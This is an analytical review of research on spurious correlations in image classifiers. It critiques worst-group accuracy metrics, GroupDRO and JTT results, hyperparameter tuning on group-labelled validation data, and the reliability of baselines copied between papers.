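Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the number of groups or classes. They call a controlled experiment "fundamentally impossible" because changing either number also changes other properties of the data, such as how quickly a network learns the features. In their comparison, the backbone also changes with the number of classes, from a network pretrained on ImageNet to one from CLIP.

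Changing the backbone alone can affect disparity more than the difference between eight and 16 groups does. Average disparity on SpuCoSun fell from 12.0 to 8.3 points for the five remedies that were also tested with a vision transformer. The same five methods average 9.9 points on UrbanCars with its ImageNet backbone. Results on SpuCoAnimals also vary widely, even with the same eight groups. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023), which used the SpuCo code of that time, reports 80.3% average accuracy and 8.3% worst-group accuracy for ERM. That disparity of 72 points is almost twice the 36.8 in version 5.

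"Fundamentally impossible" is probably too strong. SpuCoSun consists of objects pasted onto scenes, so one could build a version with two object categories instead of four, which would halve the number of groups without changing the scenes. Either the size of each minority group or the majority's share would also have to change, but experimenters could vary these separately and measure their effects. The comparison of fast-learned and slow-learned objects already works much this way.

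Later studies have not settled the matter. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) treats UrbanCars as much harder than CelebA because of both the nature of the dataset and its number of spurious correlations, but does not separate the two reasons. Many tests still use few groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) evaluates a new method on Waterbirds, CelebA, a collection of online comments, and coloured digits sorted into only two classes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes a version of the coloured digits with five classes, but does not vary the number of classes while holding the rest of the task fixed.

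### The minimum over more groups

Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, and the minimum of more measurements tends to be lower even if nothing else changes. Suppose that a network's true accuracy is 75% in every group, and that each group has 251 test images, as in SpuCoSun. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{251}}\approx 2.7\ \text{percentage points}.$$

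Some groups will score above 75% by chance and others below it, and worst-group accuracy picks out the lowest. With a normal approximation, the expected minimum is as follows:

| Groups | Expected minimum, in standard errors below the truth | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.8 |

A classifier that is equally accurate on every group would therefore show a disparity of nearly five points on SpuCoSun. Averaging over three seeds does not remove this error. The error is smaller when one group is truly much worse than the others, since that group will then have the lowest score in almost every test.

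Sampling error also depends on the size of the test set, so it doesn't rise steadily with the number of groups. UrbanCars has only 125 test images per group. If true accuracy were 90% in every group, the lowest measured group accuracy would be expected to fall 3.8 points below that. SpuCoAnimals has 500 test images per group, and the expected gap is 2.8 points if true accuracy is 75% in every group. On these assumptions, sampling error could account for about 1.5 of the 2.3 points by which disparity rises from the datasets with eight groups to SpuCoSun. It explains much less of the rise from four to eight groups.

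True differences between groups also lower the worst group's accuracy as the number of groups grows. If the groups' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of five points, the worst of four lies on average 5.1 points below the mean, and the worst of 16 lies 8.8 points below. Unlike a gap caused by sampling error, this gap means that examples in the worst group do receive worse predictions. But the larger gap with 16 groups doesn't mean that a method has more trouble with each group.

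Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for performance gaps between demographic groups. They split 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from five to 150, and compared six common measures of disparity with the true values. All six measures exaggerated the disparity, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. Unlike the calculation above, which holds group size fixed, this simulation makes the groups smaller as their number rises, so each group's measurement also becomes noisier.

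Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the group accuracies as an alternative, because its error is easy to correct. If $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy of group $k$, $\bar Y$ the mean over $K$ groups and $\hat\sigma_k$ the standard error of $Y_k$, the corrected variance is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2-\frac1K\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^2.$$

The second term is the variance that sampling error alone would produce. If group size is fixed, this term doesn't depend on the number of groups, so the corrected variance is better than a minimum for comparing datasets with four and 16 groups. The correction can change a conclusion. On census data about income, the uncorrected variance indicated clear differences between racial and age groups in how often a classifier recognized high earners. After correcting for both sampling error and the error from resampling the data, Lum and colleagues could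 no longer rule out the possibility that the groups did not differ.

### Merged minority groups

Joshi and colleagues attribute the larger disparity mainly to the difficulty of choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With more minority groups, a single configuration has to suit more groups. The methods themselves may also contribute in two ways.

One concerns group inference. UrbanCars and SpuCoSun have three minority groups in each class, which JTT and EIIL cannot keep apart. On UrbanCars, merging the minority groups can preserve part of the spurious correlation even if a method finds every minority image. Suppose that a method balances the majority group of the urban cars against a perfect but merged minority:

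| Background and object | Training data | Balancing two inferred sets | Balancing four true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, urban | 90.25% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Urban, country | 4.75% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Country, urban | 4.75% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Country, country | 0.25% | 1.3% | 25% |

In the training data, the background agrees with the class in 95% of the images. Balancing the four true groups lowers this to 50%, so the background no longer predicts the class. Balancing the two inferred sets lowers it only to 74% and leaves the rarest group rare. The object then also agrees with the class in 74% of the images, so both shortcuts still predict the class fairly well.

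Heavier upsampling would help. If the merged minority supplied 97.5% of the images drawn, neither the background nor the object would predict the class. JTT's best configuration on UrbanCars repeats the error set 50 times. If the error set contained exactly the minority images, this would raise the minority's share to 84% and reduce the agreement between background and class to 57%. The rarest group would still make up about 2% of the class.

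On SpuCoSun, the three minority groups in each class have the same size, so merging them does less harm. If a method splits the draws in each class equally between the majority group and the merged minority, each minority group gets a sixth. A classifier that used only the object would then be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% after balancing all 16 groups. Giving the merged minority three quarters of the draws would remove the correlation.

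The scores are not evidence that merging is the main problem. EIIL reaches 78.9% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with two environments, the same as GroupDRO with the true groups. On SpuCoSun, EIIL reaches 65.9% and GroupDRO 65.5%. SPARE's best configuration on both datasets divides each class into four clusters, which matches the true number of groups. It scores slightly higher than EIIL on UrbanCars but 3.7 points lower on SpuCoSun. The scores alone cannot show whether SPARE's four clusters correspond to the four groups.

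Joshi and colleagues measure the quality of inferred groups by group inference accuracy, which counts all minority groups of a class as one. The measure therefore also cannot show whether a method separates those groups, and a method that merges them but makes no other errors gets a perfect score.

### Unequal weights in GroupDRO

The other possible cause is that a network trained with GroupDRO overfits one of a class's minority groups instead of learning what defines the class. Joshi and colleagues suspect this because, at the end of training on SpuCoSun, GroupDRO's weights differed greatly between minority groups of the same class, although these groups have the same number of images. Waterbirds and CelebA have at most one minority group per class, so this cannot happen there.

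Such differences arise because GroupDRO multiplies a group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$ at every update, so a small but lasting difference in loss compounds. Suppose the loss is 0.1 higher on one minority group than on another and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After 100 updates of both groups, the harder group's weight is 2.7 times that of the easier one. After 500 updates, it is 148 times as large. In practice, the extra weight lowers the loss on the harder group, which slows the divergence.

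GroupDRO is supposed to give more weight to groups that are harder to fit, but unequal weights become a problem if the difference has an accidental cause. A minority group in SpuCoSun has only about 35 training images, so a few confusing scenes could keep its loss high. The extra weight would then mostly lead the model to memorize those scenes.

Joshi and colleagues support their explanation by claiming that group balancing outperforms GroupDRO on all datasets, especially those with more groups or classes. Group balancing leads by 2.4 points on Waterbirds, 3.8 on UrbanCars, 2.8 on SpuCoAnimals and 4.4 on SpuCoSun, but GroupDRO leads by 0.8 on CelebA. The SpuCoSun lead is doubtful because it depends on the score that may be a copying error. On the fast-learned version of SpuCoSun, which has the same 16 groups, GroupDRO scores 64.7% and group balancing 64.4%.

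SpuCoAnimals has only one minority group per class, so unequal weights among the minority groups of one class cannot explain GroupDRO's deficit there. The deficit seems to be real, since *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* also reports that group balancing beats GroupDRO on this dataset, by 41.1% to 36.7%. GroupDRO may therefore have a more general weakness on the harder datasets, such as unstable training from constantly changing weights, which Joshi and colleagues also suggest.

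### Accuracy without the pasted object

A remedy can raise worst-group accuracy only as far as the core feature allows. On SpuCoSun, the tests without the pasted object put this limit between 71.3% (central square masked out) and 82.8% (original scenes).

Group balancing's 69.9% is only 1.4 points below the masked result, which is less than the standard error of a single group's accuracy (about 2.9 points). If that score is a copying error, the best remedy is SSA, which is 2.6 points below the masked result. So the significant room for improvement that Joshi and colleagues see exists only if the true ceiling is well above the masked result.

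The remedies also have a harder task than the networks in these tests. With the object masked or absent, ERM can learn the scenes from all 28,092 training images with no shortcut available. Group balancing draws three quarters of its samples in each class from only about 105 minority images, so it repeats them many times. Even if a remedy made the network ignore the object entirely, that network might still be less accurate than one trained without objects.

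Part of the disparity on SpuCoSun is also unrelated to the object. On the masked scenes, which have no spurious feature, the 16 groups average 75.9% accuracy and the worst group is 4.6 points below that mean. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about this size. The corrected variance of Lum and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The measured variance of the 16 accuracies is 11.6 squared points, of which sampling error accounts for about 7.3. The remaining 4.3 correspond to a true standard deviation of only 2.1 points. Some of this remaining variation reflects differences between the classes, whose average accuracies range from 72.6% for recreational scenes to 78.9% for infrastructure.

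The 4.6-point disparity uses a plain average over groups, while the disparities in the main table weight each group by its share of the training set. With those weights, the masked network has an average accuracy of 78.7% and a disparity of 7.4 points, assuming that the group numbers follow the order in which Joshi and colleagues list the classes and objects. Group balancing with the objects in place has an only slightly larger disparity of 9.2 points. Weighting raises the masked network's disparity because its four majority groups score 3.8 points more than the minority groups. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the mask may have left some trace of the objects.

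These ceilings apply only to the CLIP ResNet50. With the vision transformer, PDE reached 89.2% worst-group accuracy on SpuCoSun, well above even the 82.8% that the ResNet50 achieved without any pasted objects. Switching to a better backbone can improve accuracy a great deal, even though a better remedy probably would not help the ResNet50 much.

### Four classes instead of two

To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of groups, Joshi and colleagues compare UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals, which both have eight groups. They report that the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy across methods is near zero on UrbanCars but strongly negative on SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes.

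The correlations calculated from their main table depend heavily on which methods one includes:

| Methods included | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight remedies | +0.09 | −0.37 | −0.65 |
| Eight remedies without JTT | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.18 |
| Eight remedies and ERM | −0.66 | +0.12 | −0.89 |

Across all eight remedies, the correlation on SpuCoAnimals is moderately negative. This comes entirely from JTT, which has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the eight. Without JTT, the correlation is positive on both datasets with four classes. Adding ERM reverses the comparison between UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals. These correlations are computed over only eight or nine points, so they are weak evidence for a general claim.

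Average accuracy trades off against worst-group accuracy on some datasets, but the number of classes does not determine which ones. Compared with ERM, the eight remedies together lower average accuracy by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, 4.4 on UrbanCars and 15.5 on SpuCoSun. They raise it by 6.8 points on CelebA and 2.4 on SpuCoAnimals.

The average accuracy lost by ignoring a shortcut depends on how much better the shortcut works on the majority groups than the core feature does. On SpuCoSun, a classifier that relied entirely on the object would have an average accuracy of 98.5%, whereas a network given only the scene gets between 76% and 87%, so ignoring the object must lower average accuracy by at least ten points. On UrbanCars, the type of car is easier to recognize, and the remedies still average 92%. The backgrounds in SpuCoAnimals are a much weaker shortcut because landbirds and big dogs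 both appear mostly on grass, so a network loses little accuracy by ignoring them. More classes can increase the loss if they make the core feature harder to learn, but a hard task with two classes could have the same effect.

The part of the claim that holds up better is that the remedies differ more on the datasets with four classes. Their average accuracies span 3.2 points on UrbanCars, 8.5 on SpuCoAnimals and 12.7 on SpuCoSun. Without JTT, they span 3.2, 4.9 and 7.8 points. However, lower accuracy also leaves more room for differences.

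A plausible explanation for JTT's unusual position is that a network makes more ordinary mistakes when there are more classes. These mistakes have nothing to do with the spurious feature, but the error set includes them along with the mistakes it is meant to find. If a network confuses 5% of the majority images with each of the other classes, the invented class of 950 majority and 50 minority images has about 48 majority errors with two classes and 143 with four. If the network also misclassifies 40 of the minority images in both cases, the precision of the error set falls from 46% with two classes to 22% with four.

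SpuCoAnimals is a more extreme case. Each class has 10,000 majority and 500 minority training images. If the reference model made errors at the same rates as ERM did on the test set, and all minority groups were as hard as the worst one, it would misclassify about 2,240 majority and 305 minority images per class. The error set would have a precision of 12%. Even if it contained every minority image, its precision could not exceed about 20%. On UrbanCars, the same network would misclassify only about 140 images per class, while each class has about 390 minority images, so no such limit applies.

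Upsampling this error set by a factor of 100, which worked best on SpuCoAnimals, would raise the minority's share of the class from 5% to only 12%. Most of the extra images would be difficult majority images, such as waterbirds that resemble landbirds or small dogs that resemble big ones. Training on them should help the network tell the classes apart in general. This matches JTT's results. Its average accuracy is 7.8 points higher than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is the lowest of any remedy.

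Joshi and colleagues draw the related conclusion that, with more classes, finding minority images is no longer enough, and a method must upsample images that represent their class well and avoid outliers. This is reasonable, but they infer it from the spread of the scores and did not examine which images the methods upsampled. Group balancing and PDE make no such selection among minority images, yet they have the highest worst-group accuracies on SpuCoAnimals.

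### Several classes that share several backgrounds

More classes also allow a different kind of spurious correlation, in which a background correlates with a set of classes instead of a single one. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a dataset that can include such correlations, with four dog breeds as classes and six backgrounds. They generated 152,064 pictures with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to discard pictures in which no dog was recognizable.

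In the *one-to-one* tasks, each breed has its own usual background. In the *many-to-many* tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. Each task has two *training environments*, which are separate parts of the training data with different combinations of breeds and backgrounds. The following examples are the hard one-to-one task and the medium many-to-many task:

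| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: environment 1 | Many-to-many: environment 2 | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Desert | Mountain | Dirt or jungle |
| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Mountain | Desert | Dirt or jungle |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Dirt | Jungle | Desert or mountain |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Jungle | Dirt | Desert or mountain |

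In the one-to-one training data, the usual background appears in 97% of the pictures in one environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures all show a background that the four breeds share. In the many-to-many training data, every background appears with only two of the breeds. Desert and mountain pictures, for example, show only bulldogs and dachshunds. The network has to learn some differences between breeds to tell the two apart, but it can still use the background to rule out the other two. In the test data, this shortcut always leads to the wrong pair of breeds.

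Lynch and colleagues tested ERM, GroupDRO, IRM and three other methods that try to make a network's features similar across environments. Averaged over the six methods, test accuracy with a ResNet50 was:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 81.9 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
| Many-to-many | 81.2 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

CausIRL did best on the hard many-to-many task, scoring 68.9% compared with 58.7% for ERM. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on five of the six tests. On the sixth, the medium one-to-one test, it could get at most a quarter of the pictures right. These are the corgis, which it might classify correctly because they appear on snow, a background missing from that task's training data. So even ERM evidently relied considerably on the dogs. On new pictures with the same backgrounds as in training, every method scored between 98% and 99%.

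The many-to-many tasks are much harder at two of the three levels, but shared backgrounds may not be the only reason. The one-to-one training data, unlike the many-to-many data, also include pictures in which the background gives no clue to the breed. Lynch and colleagues defined the levels only by how well ERM performed on different combinations of breeds and backgrounds. They also reused the hyperparameters from the hard many-to-many task for the easy and medium ones.

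These scores are not comparable with those of Joshi and colleagues. They measure accuracy over a whole test set rather than on its worst group, and Lynch and colleagues chose configurations by accuracy on held-out training data, without using any pictures of the reversed combinations.

The many-to-many tasks pose a more basic problem for group inference than a low-precision error set. The four breeds and four backgrounds make 16 groups, but eight of these have no training images, so there is no minority for JTT, EIIL or SPARE to find. If a reference model learned to use the background, its error set would contain only ordinary confusions between the two breeds that share a background. Group balancing with true labels cannot help either, because it cannot sample absent groups.

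The two environments help only in part. In the medium task, bulldogs and dachshunds swap backgrounds between the environments, so a method that looks for stable relations can learn that a desert does not distinguish the two breeds. But in both environments, a desert rules out Labradors and corgis. That relation is as stable as the one between a dog's shape and its breed, so invariance is no basis for discarding it. This is an example of the failure Chen and colleagues described, in which a spurious feature relates to the label in the same way in every group.

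*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Waterbirds that has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. As in the earlier example of shapes and colours, these data cannot show which feature is spurious. The paper adds the missing information by giving the method the name of the category that both classes belong to, "bird". CLIP then indicates which parts of each picture relate to that word, and the method trains its final classifier on features of those parts. The corresponding word for the many-to-many tasks would be "dog". The method needs no group labels, but CLIP must be able to separate the core feature from the spurious one, and someone must know in advance what the classes have in common.

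## How tuning on worst-group validation accuracy shapes reported results

Lynch and colleagues chose their configurations without group labels. Most of the other scores quoted so far come from networks selected for their worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. These include the scores of JTT and EIIL, which use no group labels in training.

Liu and colleagues use worst-group validation accuracy to choose JTT's learning rate, ℓ2 penalty, length $T$ of the first training run, upsampling factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the epoch at which the second network stops training. On Waterbirds this takes 1,199 group labels, a quarter as many as the training set would need. But the validation set is balanced, so about 600 of its images belong to minority groups, compared with 240 in the training set. If the classes have the same proportions in both sets, about 139 validation images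 show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 training images. JTT can therefore be tuned on more minority images than GroupDRO has for training.

### JTT tuned by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured how much this checking contributes. They tuned three methods that use no group labels in training, first by average and then by worst-group validation accuracy. One was CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fraction of training images that currently have the highest losses. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

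| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Tuning by average accuracy lowers JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three methods, when tuned this way, score below the ERM network in the same study, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% when tuned by worst-group accuracy. JTT's two scores are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM networks trained until they fitted every image. Without group labels for tuning, JTT had practically no advantage over ordinary training on these datasets.

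Liu and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy usually leads to a weaker ℓ2 penalty and more epochs. These settings let a network memorize the minority images, and upsampling images that the network already fits has little effect.

### ERM and JTT with the same search

A fair comparison gives every method the same search and the same selection rule. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets, drawing 50 random configurations for each method on each dataset and training every configuration five times. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. They chose the configuration and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy.

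JTT's gain over ERM almost disappeared:

| Dataset | JTT minus ERM, Liu and colleagues | JTT minus ERM, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +14.1 | +0.1 |
| CelebA | +33.9 | −4.1 |
| MultiNLI | +4.7 | −0.1 |
| CivilComments | +11.9 | +6.5 |
| Average | +16.2 | +0.6 |

The one clear remaining gain, on CivilComments, probably has little to do with finding minority groups. Sampling the two classes equally often, without inferring groups, raised worst-group accuracy there to 67.5%, compared with 67.8% for JTT. Liu and colleagues themselves note that balancing the classes works about as well as GroupDRO on this dataset.

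Most of the discrepancy between the two studies comes from ERM. Averaged over the four datasets, its worst-group accuracy is 61.3% in the first study and 73.5% in the second, while JTT's falls from 77.4% to 74.1%. CelebA, where ERM rises from 47.2% to 79.7%, accounts for two thirds of ERM's improvement.

Judging from the published settings, a difference in weight decay alone probably explains that rise of more than 30 points. Both studies chose a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128 for ERM on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001, while Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1. Liu and colleagues tried only three pairs of learning rate and weight decay, and none combined a learning rate of 0.0001 with a weight decay of 0.1. Joshi and colleagues later selected this pair, also with a batch size of 128, and measured 78.7%.

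The strong penalty also lowers average accuracy, and selecting by worst-group accuracy alone ignores that loss, however large. With the strong penalty, ERM's average accuracy on CelebA was 83.4% in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, whereas the lightly penalized network of Liu and colleagues reached 95.6%.

The equal number of draws may have put JTT at a disadvantage. On the image datasets, the ranges of Idrissi and colleagues allow 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, which has two more hyperparameters. Fifty draws can therefore cover up to 48% of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. The settings that originally gave JTT 81.1% on CelebA lie within these ranges, but JTT scored only 75.6% after the search. JTT leads by 3.9 points on average when its scores are taken from the first study and ERM's from the second. This is probably a more reasonable estimate of its lead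 than 0.6 or 16.2 points.

JTT's advantage over ERM is larger on harder datasets, even when ERM is also tuned. Joshi and colleagues found that JTT leads ERM by only about three points on Waterbirds and CelebA, but by 11.5 on UrbanCars, 18.4 on SpuCoAnimals and 26.5 on the slow-learned version of SpuCoSun. So the small gain that Idrissi and colleagues found on their four datasets does not show that group inference is useless in general.

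### Labels for validation compared with labels for training

Idrissi and colleagues also selected configurations by average validation accuracy. Every method lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by average | Selected by worst group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 57.9 | 73.5 | 15.6 |
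| JTT | No | 54.4 | 74.1 | 19.7 |
| Class balancing | No | 63.1 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Discarding examples until classes are equal | No | 45.2 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Group balancing | Yes | 61.2 | 78.4 | 17.2 |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Yes | 68.4 | 78.8 | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 65.6 | 80.5 | 14.9 |

ERM selected by worst-group accuracy scores 73.5%, eight points more than GroupDRO selected by average accuracy, although GroupDRO uses the group label of every training example. Compared with ERM without any group labels, labelling the validation set adds 15.6 points, while labelling the training set and using GroupDRO adds 7.7. The validation sets are also much smaller, so labelling them costs less. On this evidence, Idrissi and colleagues are right that group labels matter most for model selection.

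On Waterbirds, the loss may be larger in practice than reported. If the average over the balanced validation set was a plain one, minority images counted for half of it. They would count for 5% in a validation set collected the same way as the training set.

### Why the remedies are sensitive to their settings

A result about linear classifiers explains why giving some examples extra weight works only with the right regularization (weight decay or early stopping). If a straight boundary can separate the two classes of training examples, logistic regression trained long enough without regularization approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them. Only the examples closest to that boundary determine where it lies, and it stays the same whether an example counts once or 100 times. Upsampling therefore changes the path of training but not its end point. Weight decay and early stopping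 keep the classifier from reaching that end point, so the extra weight still has an effect. Discarding majority examples can change the end point itself, because it can remove some of the examples that determine the boundary.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, but the experiments fit it. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group balancing, 10.3 for GroupDRO and 9.9 for JTT. It fell by only 1.5 points for the method that discards examples until all groups are the same size.

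On Waterbirds, the best group balancing run stopped after an average of three epochs and the best GroupDRO run after six, out of a possible 360. Both used the lowest available learning rate, 0.00001, and the highest available weight decay, 1. Someone who trained these methods like an ordinary classifier would miss such settings.

Joshi and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing the worst configuration's worst-group accuracy by the best one's. This ratio was at most 30% on every dataset, and even lower on UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. If a method's best configuration scored 84% on UrbanCars, its worst would score about 25% at a ratio of 30%. Tuned ERM scores 56.8% on that dataset, so a badly tuned method can do much worse than ERM.

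This ratio depends heavily on the search range, however, because adding a learning rate so low that the network barely learns can push it towards zero. The range across the five best of Idrissi and colleagues' 50 configurations is more useful, because it shows how far the score can fall if a search finds a good configuration but misses the best. This range is 0.4 to 2.7 points for methods that train with group labels and 0.9 to 15.7 points for the others, with the widest for class balancing on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the best ERM configuration scores 85.6% and the fifth-best 79.4%. A smaller search can thus easily miss several points of ERM's accuracy, and a remedy compared with the resulting network will look better than it is.

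### Retuning on UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the paper that introduced UrbanCars, reports that mitigating one shortcut often makes a network rely more on another. For example, accuracy improves on cars with an unusual background but falls on cars with an unusual object nearby.

This can happen in UrbanCars, for example. If a method balances only the backgrounds within each class, the background no longer predicts the class, but the object still matches the class in 95% of the images on either background. A network can then recover much of its training accuracy by relying on the object.

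According to Joshi and colleagues, the methods tested in that paper had consistently poor worst-group accuracy for this reason. They retuned each method with 16 random configurations and report an average improvement of 23%, with gains of up to 37%. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but points seem more likely because they also use a percent sign for differences between two accuracies when they discuss disparity. If a method scores 79% after retuning, as EIIL and GroupDRO do, a gain of 23 points would mean it started at 56%, and a relative gain of 23% would mean it started at 64%. The improvement is large either way, although differences between the two implementations may account for some of it.

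Retuning weakens the claim that these methods can reduce reliance on one shortcut only by increasing reliance on the other. PDE reaches 84.3% worst-group accuracy and 92.2% average accuracy, so improving one group does not greatly reduce its accuracy on another. Six of the other seven methods have worst-group accuracies between 78% and 83%. JTT's is 68.3%, so it could still have a serious trade-off.

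However, worst-group accuracy alone cannot show whether the trade-off has disappeared. Because the score is the lowest accuracy across all eight groups, a network could score higher than one trained with ERM and still rely more on the object. A direct test would measure the drop in accuracy from an unusual background and from an unusual object separately, before and after retuning.

The retuning also requires labels for both spurious features. Suppose a researcher knows only about the background and has a validation set with the same proportions as the training set. A network classifies urban cars on country backgrounds with 90% accuracy if the object is urban and 30% if it is not. The researcher treats these cars as a single group and measures 87% accuracy, because 95% of them have urban objects. Tuning would favour this network even though it relies on the object. The problem described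 in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* remains for spurious features that nobody has labelled.

### ERM baselines on Waterbirds

Researchers usually measure a remedy by its gain over ERM. Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from 57.3% to 85.5%, all with a ResNet50.

The two lowest scores come from networks trained until they fitted the whole training set. Kumar measured 57.3% in 2026, with a single seed, and Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% in 2019. The three higher scores come from searches guided by worst-group validation accuracy:

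| Study | Worst-group accuracy | Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 64 | 3 settings, up to 300 epochs |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 128 | 16 random configurations, 300 epochs |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 4 | 50 random configurations, up to 360 epochs |

The search listed for Joshi and colleagues is the one they describe, but they apparently carried this score over from the 2023 version of their paper.

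The first two networks have the same learning rate and weight decay but differ by 7.5 points, so the difference must come from the batch size, the stopping epoch or chance. The third network has only four images per batch, so it makes about 1,200 updates per epoch and more than 300,000 before it stops. A network with batches of 128 makes about 11,000 updates in 300 epochs. The five best ERM configurations of Idrissi and colleagues all used small batches, about four images on average, while the other two studies used one fixed size. This suggests that small batches help ERM on Waterbirds, but none of these studies varied the batch size alone.

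The 28-point spread among these baselines is larger than any remedy's gain over ERM in the Waterbirds results of Joshi and colleagues, where SPARE has the largest gain, at 11.5 points. Kumar's method, which started from the lowest of the baselines, ends 4.7 points below the ERM network of Idrissi and colleagues. This comparison is unfair to Kumar's method, because its network was not chosen through a comparable hyperparameter search. A fair test would select both networks in the same way. The gain of more than 20% over ERM that Li and colleagues reported for NSF in 2025 also means little unless one knows how carefully they tuned ERM.

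### Scores carried from one paper to another

Differences in tuning are hard to notice when researchers take baseline scores from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues trained their own ERM, CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT networks, but took GroupDRO's scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from Sagawa and colleagues, who had trained with an extra term, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, for small groups. Liu and colleagues left this term out when they trained GroupDRO themselves on CivilComments.

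Their claim that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO therefore combines numbers from two separate papers and depends on their weak ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues trained all three methods under the same conditions and found that GroupDRO beat ERM by 7.0 points on average while JTT beat it by 0.6, so JTT closed about 9% of the gap.

Copied scores can also look like independent confirmation. The paper that introduced SPARE and the one by Joshi and colleagues report identical worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for JTT (83.1%), EIIL (83.5%) and SPARE (91.6%). The two papers share two authors, so the scores probably come from the same runs. SPARE's lead on Waterbirds would then be based on one set of experiments.

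Copying baseline scores from earlier papers is understandable, since testing 50 configurations with five runs each takes 250 training runs per method and dataset. But a copied score depends on the earlier paper's search range, batch size and stopping rule. A new method tuned over a wider range will appear better than the copied baseline even if its central idea contributes nothing.

### Noise in the validation score

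Selecting on worst-group accuracy is only as reliable as the validation set's estimate of it. Each minority group in SpuCoAnimals has 25 validation images, so the standard error for a true accuracy of 70% is about 9.2 points. If 16 configurations all have this true accuracy and their measurement errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will be on average 1.77 standard errors, or about 16 points, too high. The selected configuration would then appear to score about 86% on the group, when its true accuracy is 70%, the same as the others.

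The real inflation is smaller, partly because all configurations are scored on the same 25 images. A difficult image lowers the scores of most of them, so it gives no single configuration an advantage. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation falls from 16 to about 11 points, and at 0.8 it falls to about 7.

Selection also uses the minimum over all groups, and SpuCoAnimals has four minority groups of this size. If the true accuracy is 70% on each and errors are independent, a configuration's measured minimum exceeds 70% only when chance raises the measured accuracy of all four groups. The best of the 16 measured minimums would then be about 71% on average, because taking the minimum lowers the estimate almost as much as selecting the best configuration raises it.

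Finally, the configurations are not equally good. If two configurations differ by 20 points in true accuracy on a single group of 25 images, and their errors are independent, the worse one would score higher only about 6% of the time. If they differ by three points, it would score higher about 41% of the time. The validation set can therefore eliminate bad configurations but can hardly rank the good ones.

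Papers report accuracy on separate test images, of which SpuCoAnimals has 500 per group, rather than the inflated validation score. A small validation set does harm mainly by leading researchers to pick a configuration that is worse than the best one they tried. A method can lose a few points this way when many of its configurations have similar scores, and which method loses them depends partly on luck.

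The published error bars do not reflect this luck. Joshi and colleagues retrain the top three configurations with three seeds each, which measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, but another sample of 25 images could have put three different configurations at the top. Choosing the stopping epoch by validation accuracy adds more candidates. With 50 configurations and 360 epochs, Idrissi and colleagues had up to 18,000 candidates for each method on Waterbirds, although networks from neighbouring epochs make mostly the same errors.

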